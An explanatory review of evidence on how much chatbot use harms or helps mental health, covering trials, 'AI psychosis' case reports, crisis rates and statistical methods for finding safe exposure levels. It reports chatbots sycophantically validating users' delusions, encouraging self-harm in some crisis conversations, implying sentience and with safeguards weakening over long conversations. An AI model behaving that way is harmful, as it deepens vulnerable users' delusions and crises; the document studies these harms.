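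Loneliness also fell in the control group, probably because students were making friends as the semester went on. Without that group, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the AI. The before-and-after studies in the 2022 review have this weakness, and so does the average fall in loneliness that Fang's team observed over four weeks.

There is little evidence on dose. In one study from the 2022 review, high users improved significantly more than low users. But the researchers defined high users as people who completed one extra assessment between the first and the last, which is a poor measure of how long they spent with the tool. People who were getting better may also have been more willing to keep going. Self-selection can make heavy use of a therapy tool look more helpful than it is, and it can also make heavy use of an ordinary chatbot look more harmful.

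Benefit and harm could also follow different curves for the same person. A therapy chatbot might take several sessions to help and then add little once someone has learned its techniques, while the harm from lost human contact might keep growing for as long as they use it. The best amount of use would then be the point beyond which another session would do more harm than good, and it could be well above zero. For someone with untreated depression and few people to talk to, using the chatbot too little could be the greater risk.

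## Are some people harmed by exposure that others tolerate?

The trials of companionship and mood mostly report averages, and an average can be close to zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose a chatbot caused a catastrophic decline of 3 SD in one user in a thousand and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.003 SD. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the interval for the difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so even an average effect 16 times as large as the one in this example would have been within the margin of error.

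Counting severe cases separately would help only a little. If none of the 2,000 people in a trial has a crisis, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be 1.35 million people. Researchers therefore have to study rare harm using hospital records, chat logs and reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. These sources include severe cases that trials miss, but they are much weaker evidence about cause.

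### How a belief could amplify itself

A susceptible person might simply react more strongly to the same conversation. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that they also end up having a different conversation:

1. Someone who suspects their colleagues of excluding them asks a chatbot about a lunch they weren't invited to.
2. The chatbot tends to agree, because developers trained it partly on people's ratings, and people like to have their views confirmed.
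3. The person takes the fluent, confident reply as independent confirmation, and the suspicion hardens.
4. Their next message expresses the stronger suspicion. A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so its replies become more suspicious too.

The last two steps then repeat from a slightly more extreme position each time. As the belief grows, the person may also come to feel that the chatbot understands them better than other people do, so they talk to it more and see less of anyone who might disagree.

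On this account, several groups are at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them. People with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, which makes them more likely to have long conversations with a chatbot.

The researchers tested the idea on 300 simulated conversations about the missed lunch, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. A one-point rise in the user's paranoia therefore predicts a further rise of about 0.17 points after the chatbot replies (0.45 × 0.37). Feedback of that size would strengthen a belief without making it grow indefinitely, though the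 total also depends on how much paranoia each side carries over from its own previous message.

These simulations are weak evidence about people, since a language model told to play a paranoid person may just be good at continuing a paranoid script. The paper calls many aspects of the proposal speculative. Mills Rodrigo describes better evidence from the real chat logs of 19 people, in which the person and the chatbot also influenced each other. People could have a strong immediate effect on the delusion, while the chatbot acted as a "flywheel" that kept it going.

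### Causing illness or making it worse

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, because such widespread use should then have produced far more clinical cases. They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems and that vulnerable people seek out more intense use. They also point out that delusions have long borrowed from the technology of the day. In a case described in 1810, a man believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. A delusion about a chatbot therefore need not be a new kind of illness.

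The argument from numbers is good evidence against a common effect but not against a rare one. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, 900 million users would have 9,000 new cases annually. Those cases would be spread across so many hospitals that the increase could easily go unnoticed.

A chatbot can do serious harm by worsening an illness it did not cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient whose clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the psychosis but counted it among several factors that influenced the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline. The distinction between causing and aggravating an illness matters for estimating how many people are at risk.

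### Patient records and case reports

In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. Those 38 were 0.07% of all the patients and 30% of the 126 whose notes mentioned chatbots. The risk from using a chatbot can't be calculated from these figures, because the records do not show how many patients used one or how many cases staff missed. Some patients used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as to understand their symptoms.

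Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a similar review at a large medical center. The review linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients, and 61% of these cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. If first-episode patients made up much less than 61% of the center's patients with psychosis, this would suggest that newly ill people are more susceptible. The review doesn't show that chatbots caused the first episodes, since developing psychosis may lead someone into long conversations with a chatbot.

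Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that a support group, The Human Line Project, had collected through its website. People who believed a chatbot had harmed them wrote 95 of the reports, and the other 90 were second-hand, mostly from relatives and partners. Clinicians read each report and recorded what it mentioned:

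| Feature | Share of the 185 reports |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 56.8% |
| Delusions | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 40.5% |
| Earlier mental illness | 32.4% |
| Intensive chatbot use | 22.7% |
| Job loss | 16.8% |
| Loss of sleep | 15.7% |

Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide. In 49% of the reports involving delusions, the chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs.

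The figure for earlier mental illness is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about it. Of the people who reported their own experience, 55% already had a psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8% had a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so the results partly support Nielsen and Osler.

A risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed, and these reports provide only the first number. If these 185 cases were all the cases there were, they would be alarming among 10,000 users and very reassuring among 900 million. The reports also can't show whether intensive use is dangerous, because they don't include the share of all users who are intensive users. If that share were 5%, the 22.7% in these reports would mean that intensive users had over five times the odds of appearing in them. If it were 25%, the reports would show no sign of extra risk. Morrin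 and colleagues therefore present their findings as an early warning, not as an estimate of risk or evidence of cause.

Only 64 reports gave a length of chatbot use. The median was 12 months, which Morrin and colleagues take as a hint that risk may develop over sustained use. But many unharmed users had probably been using chatbots for about as long. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), co-written by two of the same researchers, describes a faster process in which a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

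The dates suggest another explanation, the strength of the exposure. Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. If length of use mattered most, the harm should have begun at more scattered times, depending on when each person started. The dates could also have clustered because use was growing, or because the support group began collecting reports in August 2025, when recent events were easier to remember.

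### Crisis conversations among all users

Unlike support groups and hospitals, companies can count crises among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, these rates would amount to about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

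These are rates of crises among users, whatever their cause. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were ill. The rates are also sensitive to small errors. If 5 users in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system found them all but also wrongly flagged 2 healthy users, the reported rate would be 0.07%, and two in seven of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases.

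To connect these rates with dose, OpenAI would need to report how much each person used ChatGPT before the first signs appeared, and compare that with use by similar people who showed no signs. A rise in use after the first signs would suggest that illness was driving the use.

The chatbot's reply also affects how dangerous a crisis conversation is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Within the next few messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. Most of these people's conversations were with GPT-4o. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired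 answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, so the same number of crisis conversations may do less harm with a newer model.

### Harmful replies and frequency of use

If every conversation carried the same risk of a harmful reply, people who used chatbots more often would encounter more harmful replies. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) could check this in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Clinical trials of chatbots tend to exclude people at such high risk.

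Overall, 54% of participants said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those with them, and 90% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

| Characteristic | Correlation with harmful replies |
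|---|---|
| Reliance on AI | 0.35 |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0.31 |
| Psychological distress | 0.21 |
| Frequency of use for emotional support | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Overall frequency of AI use | −0.09 (not significant) |

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that whatever explains the pattern, "it is not simple dose". One explanation is that people in crisis raise riskier subjects, so each of their conversations gives the chatbot more chances to reply badly. If so, counting conversations would miss most of the difference in exposure. The result also fits *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which reports that problematic use, marked by signs of dependency and withdrawal, correlates with mental health symptoms.

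The survey is weaker evidence against a dose effect than it appears from the table. With 202 people, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.07 runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.21, so frequency could matter as much as distress appears to. The difference between frequency and reliance is clearer. People also reported the replies from memory, and distressed people may remember more bad replies or judge ambiguous ones more harshly. Reliance could be a result of the conversations as well as a cause.

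People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, and 75% of all participants found their conversations helpful often or very often. But those with suicidal thoughts reported more harmful replies (0.57 SD), more reliance (0.47 SD) and more experiences they found harmful or destabilising (0.42 SD). The same amount of use seems to do them more harm, so a product's average satisfaction rating could be high even if its most vulnerable users fare worse.

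### Is one long conversation a separate dose?

One conversation of 200 messages may be riskier than ten conversations of 20. A chatbot without memory of past conversations starts afresh in each new one, but in a long conversation its earlier agreement with the user continues to shape its replies. *Technological folie à deux* adds that developers often test safety on short simulated conversations, while some real ones last for days.

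Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from harmed users, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so the longer half contained over 90% of the messages. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot implied it was sentient. Moore and colleagues suggest that these topics may encourage people to keep talking, or that long conversations may weaken the chatbot's safeguards against such messages. The logs can't establish whether either explanation is right, and they include no unharmed users for comparison.

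Long conversations would produce more failures even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies would have a 1% chance of including a harmful one, and a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance. But 20 conversations of 10 replies each would also have an 18% chance of including a harmful reply. Conversation length is therefore a separate dose from the total number of replies only if the risk per reply rises as the conversation goes on, or if a bad reply does more harm when it follows others.

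Some evidence suggests that the risk per reply rises as a conversation goes on. Moore and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues in which models answered a moral dilemma differently after ten rounds of discussion. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a widely reported 2023 session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which inappropriate material appeared late. Morrin and colleagues cite two sets of tests as evidence that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

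Developers can reduce the weakening of safeguards in long conversations. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. The length at which safeguards weaken therefore probably differs between models and changes with updates.

None of this shows how conversation length affects people. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss the same subjects for the same total time, either in one long conversation or in several short ones with the AI's memory switched off. The breaks would give people time to sleep or talk to someone else, so a third group could take the same breaks but return to the same conversation. If that group fared as badly as the people who talked without a break, the accumulated conversation would be a more likely cause of the harm than the lack of breaks.

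### Adolescents

The chatbot trials by Kirk's and Fang's teams enrolled only adults, so the evidence on adolescents comes mainly from surveys, individual cases and product tests. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI for companionship. Asking AI for mental health advice is less common. Mills Rodrigo reports that 13.1% of a panel aged 13 to 21 had done so, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, so the rate among younger participants must have been below 13.1%.

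The best-known cases are the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who had talked intensively with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who had used ChatGPT. Both led to lawsuits against the companies. These cases show that a chatbot can be closely involved in an adolescent's crisis, but not how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. Only 13 of the 185 reports to the support group concerned someone under 18, but adolescents may be less likely than adults to find such a group and fill in its form.

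Among the adults surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues, younger people reported more harmful replies and worse outcomes, though they did not use AI more often. This suggests that they were more susceptible or had different conversations. The participants' average age was 38, so we can only guess whether the result applies to a 14-year-old. By contrast, Perlis and colleagues found no clear link between daily AI use and depression among younger adults.

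Companies have added protections for younger users, with mixed results. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports that the system meant to warn families failed. These failures make harmful exposure more likely, but they do not show whether it takes less exposure to harm adolescents than adults. A deactivation experiment with adolescents who already use chatbots, and whose parents consent, could provide some evidence without exposing anyone to more AI.

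## Can the data show whether a threshold exists?

A chatbot may harm some people at a dose that others tolerate, so a limit based on a threshold would have to protect the most susceptible users. Such a limit also assumes that a threshold exists, which is hard to show. Researchers who study dust, asbestos and air pollution have the same problem, and most of their methods and difficulties also apply to AI use.

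### Fitting a broken line

The usual test is to fit several curves to the same data and see which predicts best. One is a straight line. Another is a smooth curve such as a spline, which joins short curved pieces and can follow almost any gradual bend. The third is a broken line, which changes slope at a single point:

E(d) = E₀ + a × d + b × max(0, d − T)

Here T is the breakpoint, a is the slope below it and a + b is the slope above it. For a threshold, a has to be zero. A change of slope isn't enough, because the effect may be weaker at low doses without being absent.

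In *chngpt*, Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) describe a program that looks for the threshold, T. It tries up to 500 candidate values, fits an ordinary regression at each, and keeps the one that makes the data most probable. The best of so many candidates will fit well partly by luck, so the program compares it with the best result the same search would produce by chance. It also calculates an interval for T. If the researcher sets the program to assume that the dose has no effect below T, a significant result shows only that the dose has some effect, not that there is a threshold, because a straight-line relationship could also produce that result.

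Fong and colleagues give the example of 236 mothers with HIV, 79 of whom passed the virus to their babies. The risk began to fall only when a measure of the mother's antibodies exceeded 7.4 (95% interval 5.5 to 8.2). To check this, they repeatedly fitted the model to four fifths of the mothers and tested it on the rest. The model scored 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while a model that used only the type of birth scored 0.50.

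This shows that antibodies help predict transmission, but it is weak evidence of a threshold. The check did not include a straight-line relationship with antibody level, and a smooth spline also suggested a curved relationship. A smooth curve can be very hard to rule out. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to 0, 60 or 120 minutes a day with a chatbot, and loneliness rises by 0, 2 and 8 points on a 100-point scale. A broken line that is flat up to 40 minutes and then rises by 0.1 points a minute fits these results exactly. But so does the curve E(d) = E₀ + d²/1800, which has no threshold.

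### How sharp thresholds can produce a straight line

Differences between people can hide thresholds. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on a person until it reaches their own threshold, and harms them above it. If people's thresholds are spread evenly from 10 to 110 minutes a day, the share of people harmed at d minutes is (d − 10)/100 within that range. A quarter of people are harmed at 35 minutes, half at 60 and three quarters at 85. The share rises in a straight line, although every person has a sharp threshold. The line bends only at 10 minutes, where harm begins, and at 110, where everyone is already harmed. A study without very light users would miss the first bend, which could mark a safe level.

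*State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting where 17 experts discussed this problem for pollutants. The experts concluded that differences between people tend to "smooth and linearize" the population's curve. Existing illness can have the same effect, because even a tiny extra dose may be enough to make a few people ill if they were already close to it. Most participants therefore preferred to assume a straight line with no threshold at low doses, for other harms as well as cancer.

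Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, disagree. They argue that the causes of susceptibility multiply. If one factor makes someone three times as sensitive and another makes them five times as sensitive, together they make them fifteen times as sensitive. Many such factors produce a lognormal distribution of thresholds, which has a long tail of high values, and the population's curve is then S-shaped. The table compares this with the even spread, using a lognormal distribution that also has a quarter of people harmed at 35 minutes and half at 60:

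| Minutes a day | Harmed, if thresholds are evenly spread | Harmed, if thresholds are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 10% | 8.5% |
| 35 | 25% | 25% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 85 | 75% | 67% |
| 110 | 100% | 78% |

In a study of 400 people who use a chatbot for 20 minutes a day, chance alone would typically move the measured rate of harm by about 1.5 percentage points, so the study could easily fail to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 8.5%. Yet five minutes a day is completely safe in one of these cases and harms one person in a thousand in the other. If hundreds of millions of people used the product for five minutes a day, that would be hundreds of thousands of people harmed.

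Rhomberg and colleagues also argue that living things resist small disturbances. If many people were close to becoming ill, a brief exposure should harm them as much as a long one, and for most chemicals it doesn't. The team included consultants and a Dow Chemical scientist, and thresholds can justify looser limits, but their point about multiplication is sound regardless. Nobody knows how people's thresholds for chatbots are distributed.

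### Errors in the dose

Many surveys ask people to estimate their own use, and these estimates are often wrong. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' reports with their activity logs. For about 60% of users, the logged time fell within the range they had reported, give or take 25%. Almost all the others reported more time than the logs showed.

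Random errors in measured dose make a threshold harder to see, because some people who are above it appear to be below it. Harm then seems to begin at a lower dose and rise more gently. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith, who work for a consulting firm, tested how much this matters for air pollution in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds* (2022). They simulated two million men in 100 cities over 20 years. In one version, pollution did no harm up to 8.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and each microgram above that raised the risk of death by 1%.

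A standard test favoured the threshold over a straight line in 99 of 100 runs when errors in measured pollution were small (a standard deviation of 1 microgram). This fell to 71 runs when the errors were twice as large and 37 when they were four times as large. Glasgow and colleagues also made the test unrealistically easy by giving it the correct threshold. When each microgram raised the risk by only 0.25%, the test never detected the threshold, even with the smallest errors and two million people.

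Errors also move the apparent threshold. When each microgram raised the risk by 5%, the test always detected a threshold, but with the largest errors the best-fitting threshold was below the true one in 75 of 100 runs. Over-reporting raises the apparent threshold. If everyone reported twice their real chatbot use, a threshold of 40 minutes would appear at 80 minutes. In a survey with both kinds of error, the apparent threshold could be above or below the true one.

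Dividing people into light and heavy users does not reliably show whether a threshold exists. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* split a million simulated people into groups by exposure. Even when the true relationship was a straight line, the estimated effect changed with the cut-off and tended to be largest at extreme cut-offs. A researcher who tried several cut-offs and reported the one with the largest effect would seem to have found a threshold where there was none.

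Logs and random assignment help, but people may still receive a different dose from the one researchers intended. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* asked participants to use a well-being app twice a week, but they used it 3.49 days a week on average.

Whether a threshold appears can also depend on how dose is measured. Goodman, Rhomberg and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in defining thresholds for health effects*, describe research on German porcelain workers who breathed in silica dust. The research found a threshold for the average intensity of exposure but none for cumulative exposure. Chatbot use might similarly have a threshold in minutes a day but not in total hours over several years.

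The same review covers models of one type of asbestos that put the threshold anywhere from about 26 to 162 units of cumulative exposure. Goodman and colleagues believe thresholds exist, but they agree with two asbestos researchers who called it "virtually impossible" to confirm one directly from human data.

### Too few doses

Most AI trials compare only two doses, which can't show a threshold because a straight line fits any two points. A trial needs at least two doses below the threshold (one of them can be zero) to show that the outcome stays flat, and two above it to show the rise. Because nobody knows beforehand where the threshold is, a trial would probably need more than four doses.

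The data also have to cover doses both well below and well above any threshold. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, nobody averaged as much as 28 minutes a day, so the trial could not have detected a threshold at an hour. The deactivation experiment had the opposite problem because it admitted no light users. Surveys cover a wider range of use but often include very few heavy users. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, 638 people used AI for their mental health in a typical week, but only 99 counted as heavy users.

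A small dose with no significant effect is not necessarily below a threshold. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks, while others played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Ten minutes may be below a threshold, but the chatbot may also have no effect at any dose, or an effect too small for the trial to detect. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, so ten minutes may be enough to affect another outcome.

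Ruling out a small effect takes a very large trial. In the earlier example with three doses, the biggest gap between the smooth curve and the broken line below 60 minutes is at 40 minutes, where the curve predicts a rise of 0.9 points and the broken line predicts none. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the effect is proportional to the dose, halving the dose halves the effect and quadruples the number of people needed. The evidence is therefore weakest at low doses, where a safe level would be.

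### When people choose the dose

When people choose how much they use AI, a threshold can appear in the data even if AI causes no harm. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. If chatbots were harmless but severely distressed people tended to use them for more than two hours a day, average distress would be flat up to two hours and rise sharply above it. A broken line would fit well and also pass the check on held-out data, because the people in that data had chosen their doses in the same way.

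Self-selection can hide a real threshold too. In the year-long Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using the service. Anyone who stopped because the service made them miserable would count as having a current dose of zero, which would raise the apparent harm at the lowest dose.

Part of a dose-response curve can also be flat because opposite effects cancel out, as the mixed results for different uses of AI in *Beyond Frequency* suggest. A dose with no average effect could therefore help some people and harm others.

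Some statistical models cannot show a threshold even if one exists. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the link between using Character.AI for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used it more intensely. But in its statistical model, the link had to strengthen by the same amount with each step in intensity, so the analysis could not have shown a level below which intensity made no difference.

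### What happened with screen time

Researchers have already tried to find limits for screen time, using data with most of these problems. In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2017) analysed a survey of 120,115 English adolescents. Well-being was highest at moderate amounts of screen time, so the data seemed to show an amount that was "just right".

In *Moderate amounts of screen time may not be bad for teenagers’ well-being* (2017), a press release, the Oxford Internet Institute presented the turning points as suggested limits. The weekday limits were 1 hour 40 minutes for video games, 1 hour 57 minutes for smartphones, 3 hours 41 minutes for videos and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers. The highest weekend limit was 4 hours 50 minutes, nearly three times the lowest weekday limit.

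These turning points came from quadratic curves, which bend gradually and have no point where harm suddenly begins, so they are not thresholds. On such a curve, someone half an hour past the peak loses only a sixteenth as much well-being as someone two hours past it. A teenager who used a smartphone for two hours would hardly differ from one who stopped at the limit. According to the release, the effect of excessive use was 1% or less, about a third the size of the benefit of sleeping well or regularly eating breakfast. The teenagers also chose their own screen time, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if they changed it.

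Other data gave different answers. *Associations between screen time and lower psychological well-being among children and adolescents* (Twenge and Campbell, 2018) studied 40,337 Americans aged 2 to 17 and found lower well-being among those who spent more than one hour a day on screens. *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing* tested for a curve with squared terms and by dividing users into thirds, and found little support for the Goldilocks hypothesis. The studies covered different age groups and asked different questions, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a real threshold should have been easier to find again.

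Researchers then argued about whether the association was large enough to matter. According to the review *The associations between screen time and mental health in adolescents*, Orben and Przybylski found a small negative association. In another paper, they used time diaries, in which people record what they do during the day, and found no meaningful link. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) replied in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* that an ordinary correlation measures only the straight-line part of a relationship and can hide a curve. In the main dataset, they found that heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users.

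A small correlation and a large increase in risk for heavy users can both be true of the same data. Suppose one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and 20% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of the rest. The risk has doubled, but the correlation is only about 0.1, and heavy use accounts for about 1% of the variation in depression. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* cites similarly small correlations, from −0.01 between happiness and reading news online to −0.11 between happiness and internet use. Correlations this small therefore can't rule out a substantial risk for heavy users, though even a doubled risk wouldn't show that screens caused the depression.

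Studies that follow people over time are better evidence of cause, and they give less reason for concern. *Survey Showed That Limiting Daily Screen Time Could Help* cites a review that found small to negligible longitudinal associations between screen time and mental health, but it still used a survey to look for daily limits. *Type of screen time moderates effects on outcomes in 4013 children* questions whether guidelines should assume that less is always better, because the effects depended on what children did on their screens. A single limit on chatbot minutes would likewise ignore what people use the chatbot for.

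### Which AI studies could have found a threshold?

The study by Fang and colleagues is probably the best source for a first look at time spent with chatbots, because it measured each person's minutes instead of asking for an estimate. The team fitted straight lines to the data. A line whose slope can change at some point could show whether loneliness stays flat up to a certain amount of daily use, but not whether the chatbot caused any rise after that.

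The table covers the main studies that compared amounts or strengths of AI exposure:

| Study | Doses compared | Could it have detected a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Five levels of warmth, randomly assigned; one session or a month of sessions, not randomly assigned | Possibly for warmth, with a broken line; not for amount of use, because there were only two schedules |
| Wu and colleagues | No AI, expensive help or cheap help, randomly assigned | No, because three averages fit both a threshold and a smooth curve |
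| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks with or without hidden persuasion, randomly assigned | No, because it assigned only one amount of hidden persuasion |
| Zhao and colleagues | One or fourteen days without AI, randomly assigned | No, because there were two levels and no light users |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | About ten minutes a day with a chatbot or word games | No, because there were only two levels |
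| Fang and colleagues | About 1 to 28 minutes a day, chosen by participants | A bend within that range, but not its cause |
| Perlis and colleagues, survey of US adults | Self-reported frequency, from never to several times a day | A rough bend at most, and not its cause |
| Zhang and colleagues | Self-reported intensity over about a year | A bend at most, with many of the heaviest users missing |
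| *The Rise of AI Companions* | Self-reported intensity at one time | Not with the model it used, which assumed a steady change |

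## How could a safe level of exposure be found?

Regulators set limits for most chemicals without first proving that a threshold exists. They look for an amount at which harm is too rare or too slight to matter, then set the limit lower to allow for what they don't know. The same approach to chatbots would not require finding a level of use at which harm rises sharply, but someone would have to decide which harms count and how many cases are acceptable.

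### The highest dose with no visible harm

The older method uses the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study at which researchers detected no adverse effect. Suppose an experiment assigned people to 0, 15, 30 or 60 minutes of chatbot use a day, and only the 60-minute group became significantly lonelier than the 0-minute group. The NOAEL would be 30 minutes a day.

The 30 minutes may be harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm. If a dose caused a crisis in 3% of people, a study of 100 people would still see no cases about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). Zero cases among 100 people is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 3%, which would mean 30,000 crises among a million users. The EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) gives similar figures for animals. With no cases among 50 animals, the true rate could be 7%, and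 with none among 10 it could be 31%. (The agency uses a slightly stricter standard, which would give 3.6% for 100 people.)

Small studies therefore tend to produce high NOAELs, so a company that wanted a generous limit would have an incentive to fund small studies. The EPA cites simulations and reanalyses of animal data in which doses that qualified as NOAELs harmed 5% to 20% more animals, on average, than no dose.

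The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses in the study. If no dose has a significant effect, the highest one becomes the NOAEL. In the three-week trial of a companion chatbot, about ten minutes of use a day had no significant effect on loneliness. Ten minutes would therefore be the NOAEL, but only because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot for longer.

### The benchmark dose

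The EPA now prefers the benchmark dose, and so does the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose scientific committee sets out its method in a guide by More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a small increase in harm, called the benchmark response.
2. Fit a curve to the results from all the doses.
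3. Find the dose at which the curve reaches the benchmark response. This is the benchmark dose.
4. Calculate how low that dose could plausibly be, given the uncertainty in the data, and use this lower bound instead.
5. Divide the lower bound by a safety factor.

For outcomes that people either have or don't have, both agencies usually express the benchmark response as extra risk:

extra risk = (risk at the dose − risk with no exposure) / (1 − risk with no exposure)

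Dividing by 1 minus the starting risk leaves out people who would have had the problem anyway. An extra risk of 5% means the dose harms one in twenty of the people who would otherwise have been fine.

As an invented example, suppose 4% of people who don't use a chatbot become depressed within a year, and each daily minute of use raises that risk by 0.08 percentage points. An extra risk of 5% means 5% of the 96% who wouldn't otherwise become depressed, or 4.8 percentage points. The benchmark dose is then 4.8/0.08, or 60 minutes a day. If the data can't rule out a slope as steep as 0.12 points per minute, the lower bound is 4.8/0.12, or 40 minutes. Dividing by a safety factor of 2 gives a limit of 20 minutes a day.

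Twenty minutes would not be harmless. The invented line has no threshold, so 20 minutes a day adds 1.6 points of risk, or one additional case of depression for every 63 people. The limit also depends heavily on the benchmark response:

| Extra risk chosen in advance | Benchmark dose (minutes a day) | Lower bound | Limit with a safety factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 5% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
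| 1% | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The EPA asks assessors to always report the dose that gives 10% extra risk, so that others can compare chemicals. The figure is 10% because most animal studies can't detect much less than that. For human data, assessors often use 1%. The guidance leaves the choice of percentage for setting an actual limit to judgement in each case.

The benchmark dose reverses the incentive to run small studies. If a smaller study found the same slope of 0.08 but couldn't rule out 0.24, the lower bound on the benchmark dose would be 20 minutes and the limit would be 10 minutes. A company that wanted a looser limit would have to pay for better data.

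The safe level also depends on the shape of the curve. More and colleagues recommend fitting several curves and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit better. But every curve in their set either always rises or always falls, so the method can't fit the inverted U that Kirk and colleagues found for warmth. Assessors may leave out a high dose if some other effect distorted its result. More and colleagues describe an experiment with lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, in which rats on the highest dose had fewer tumours, presumably because many had died before tumours could develop. The closest parallel in AI research is probably heavy users who quit before a study ends. People's dislike of a very warm chatbot wouldn't justify leaving out that dose, because the dislike is part of their response to warmth.

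Loneliness scores are harder to use because they have no natural cutoff between people who are harmed and people who aren't. The EPA prefers a benchmark based on the smallest change that experts consider meaningful. If they can't agree on one, it suggests using a change of one standard deviation (SD) in the average score. By that standard, almost every effect in the chatbot trials would be too small to matter. For example, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

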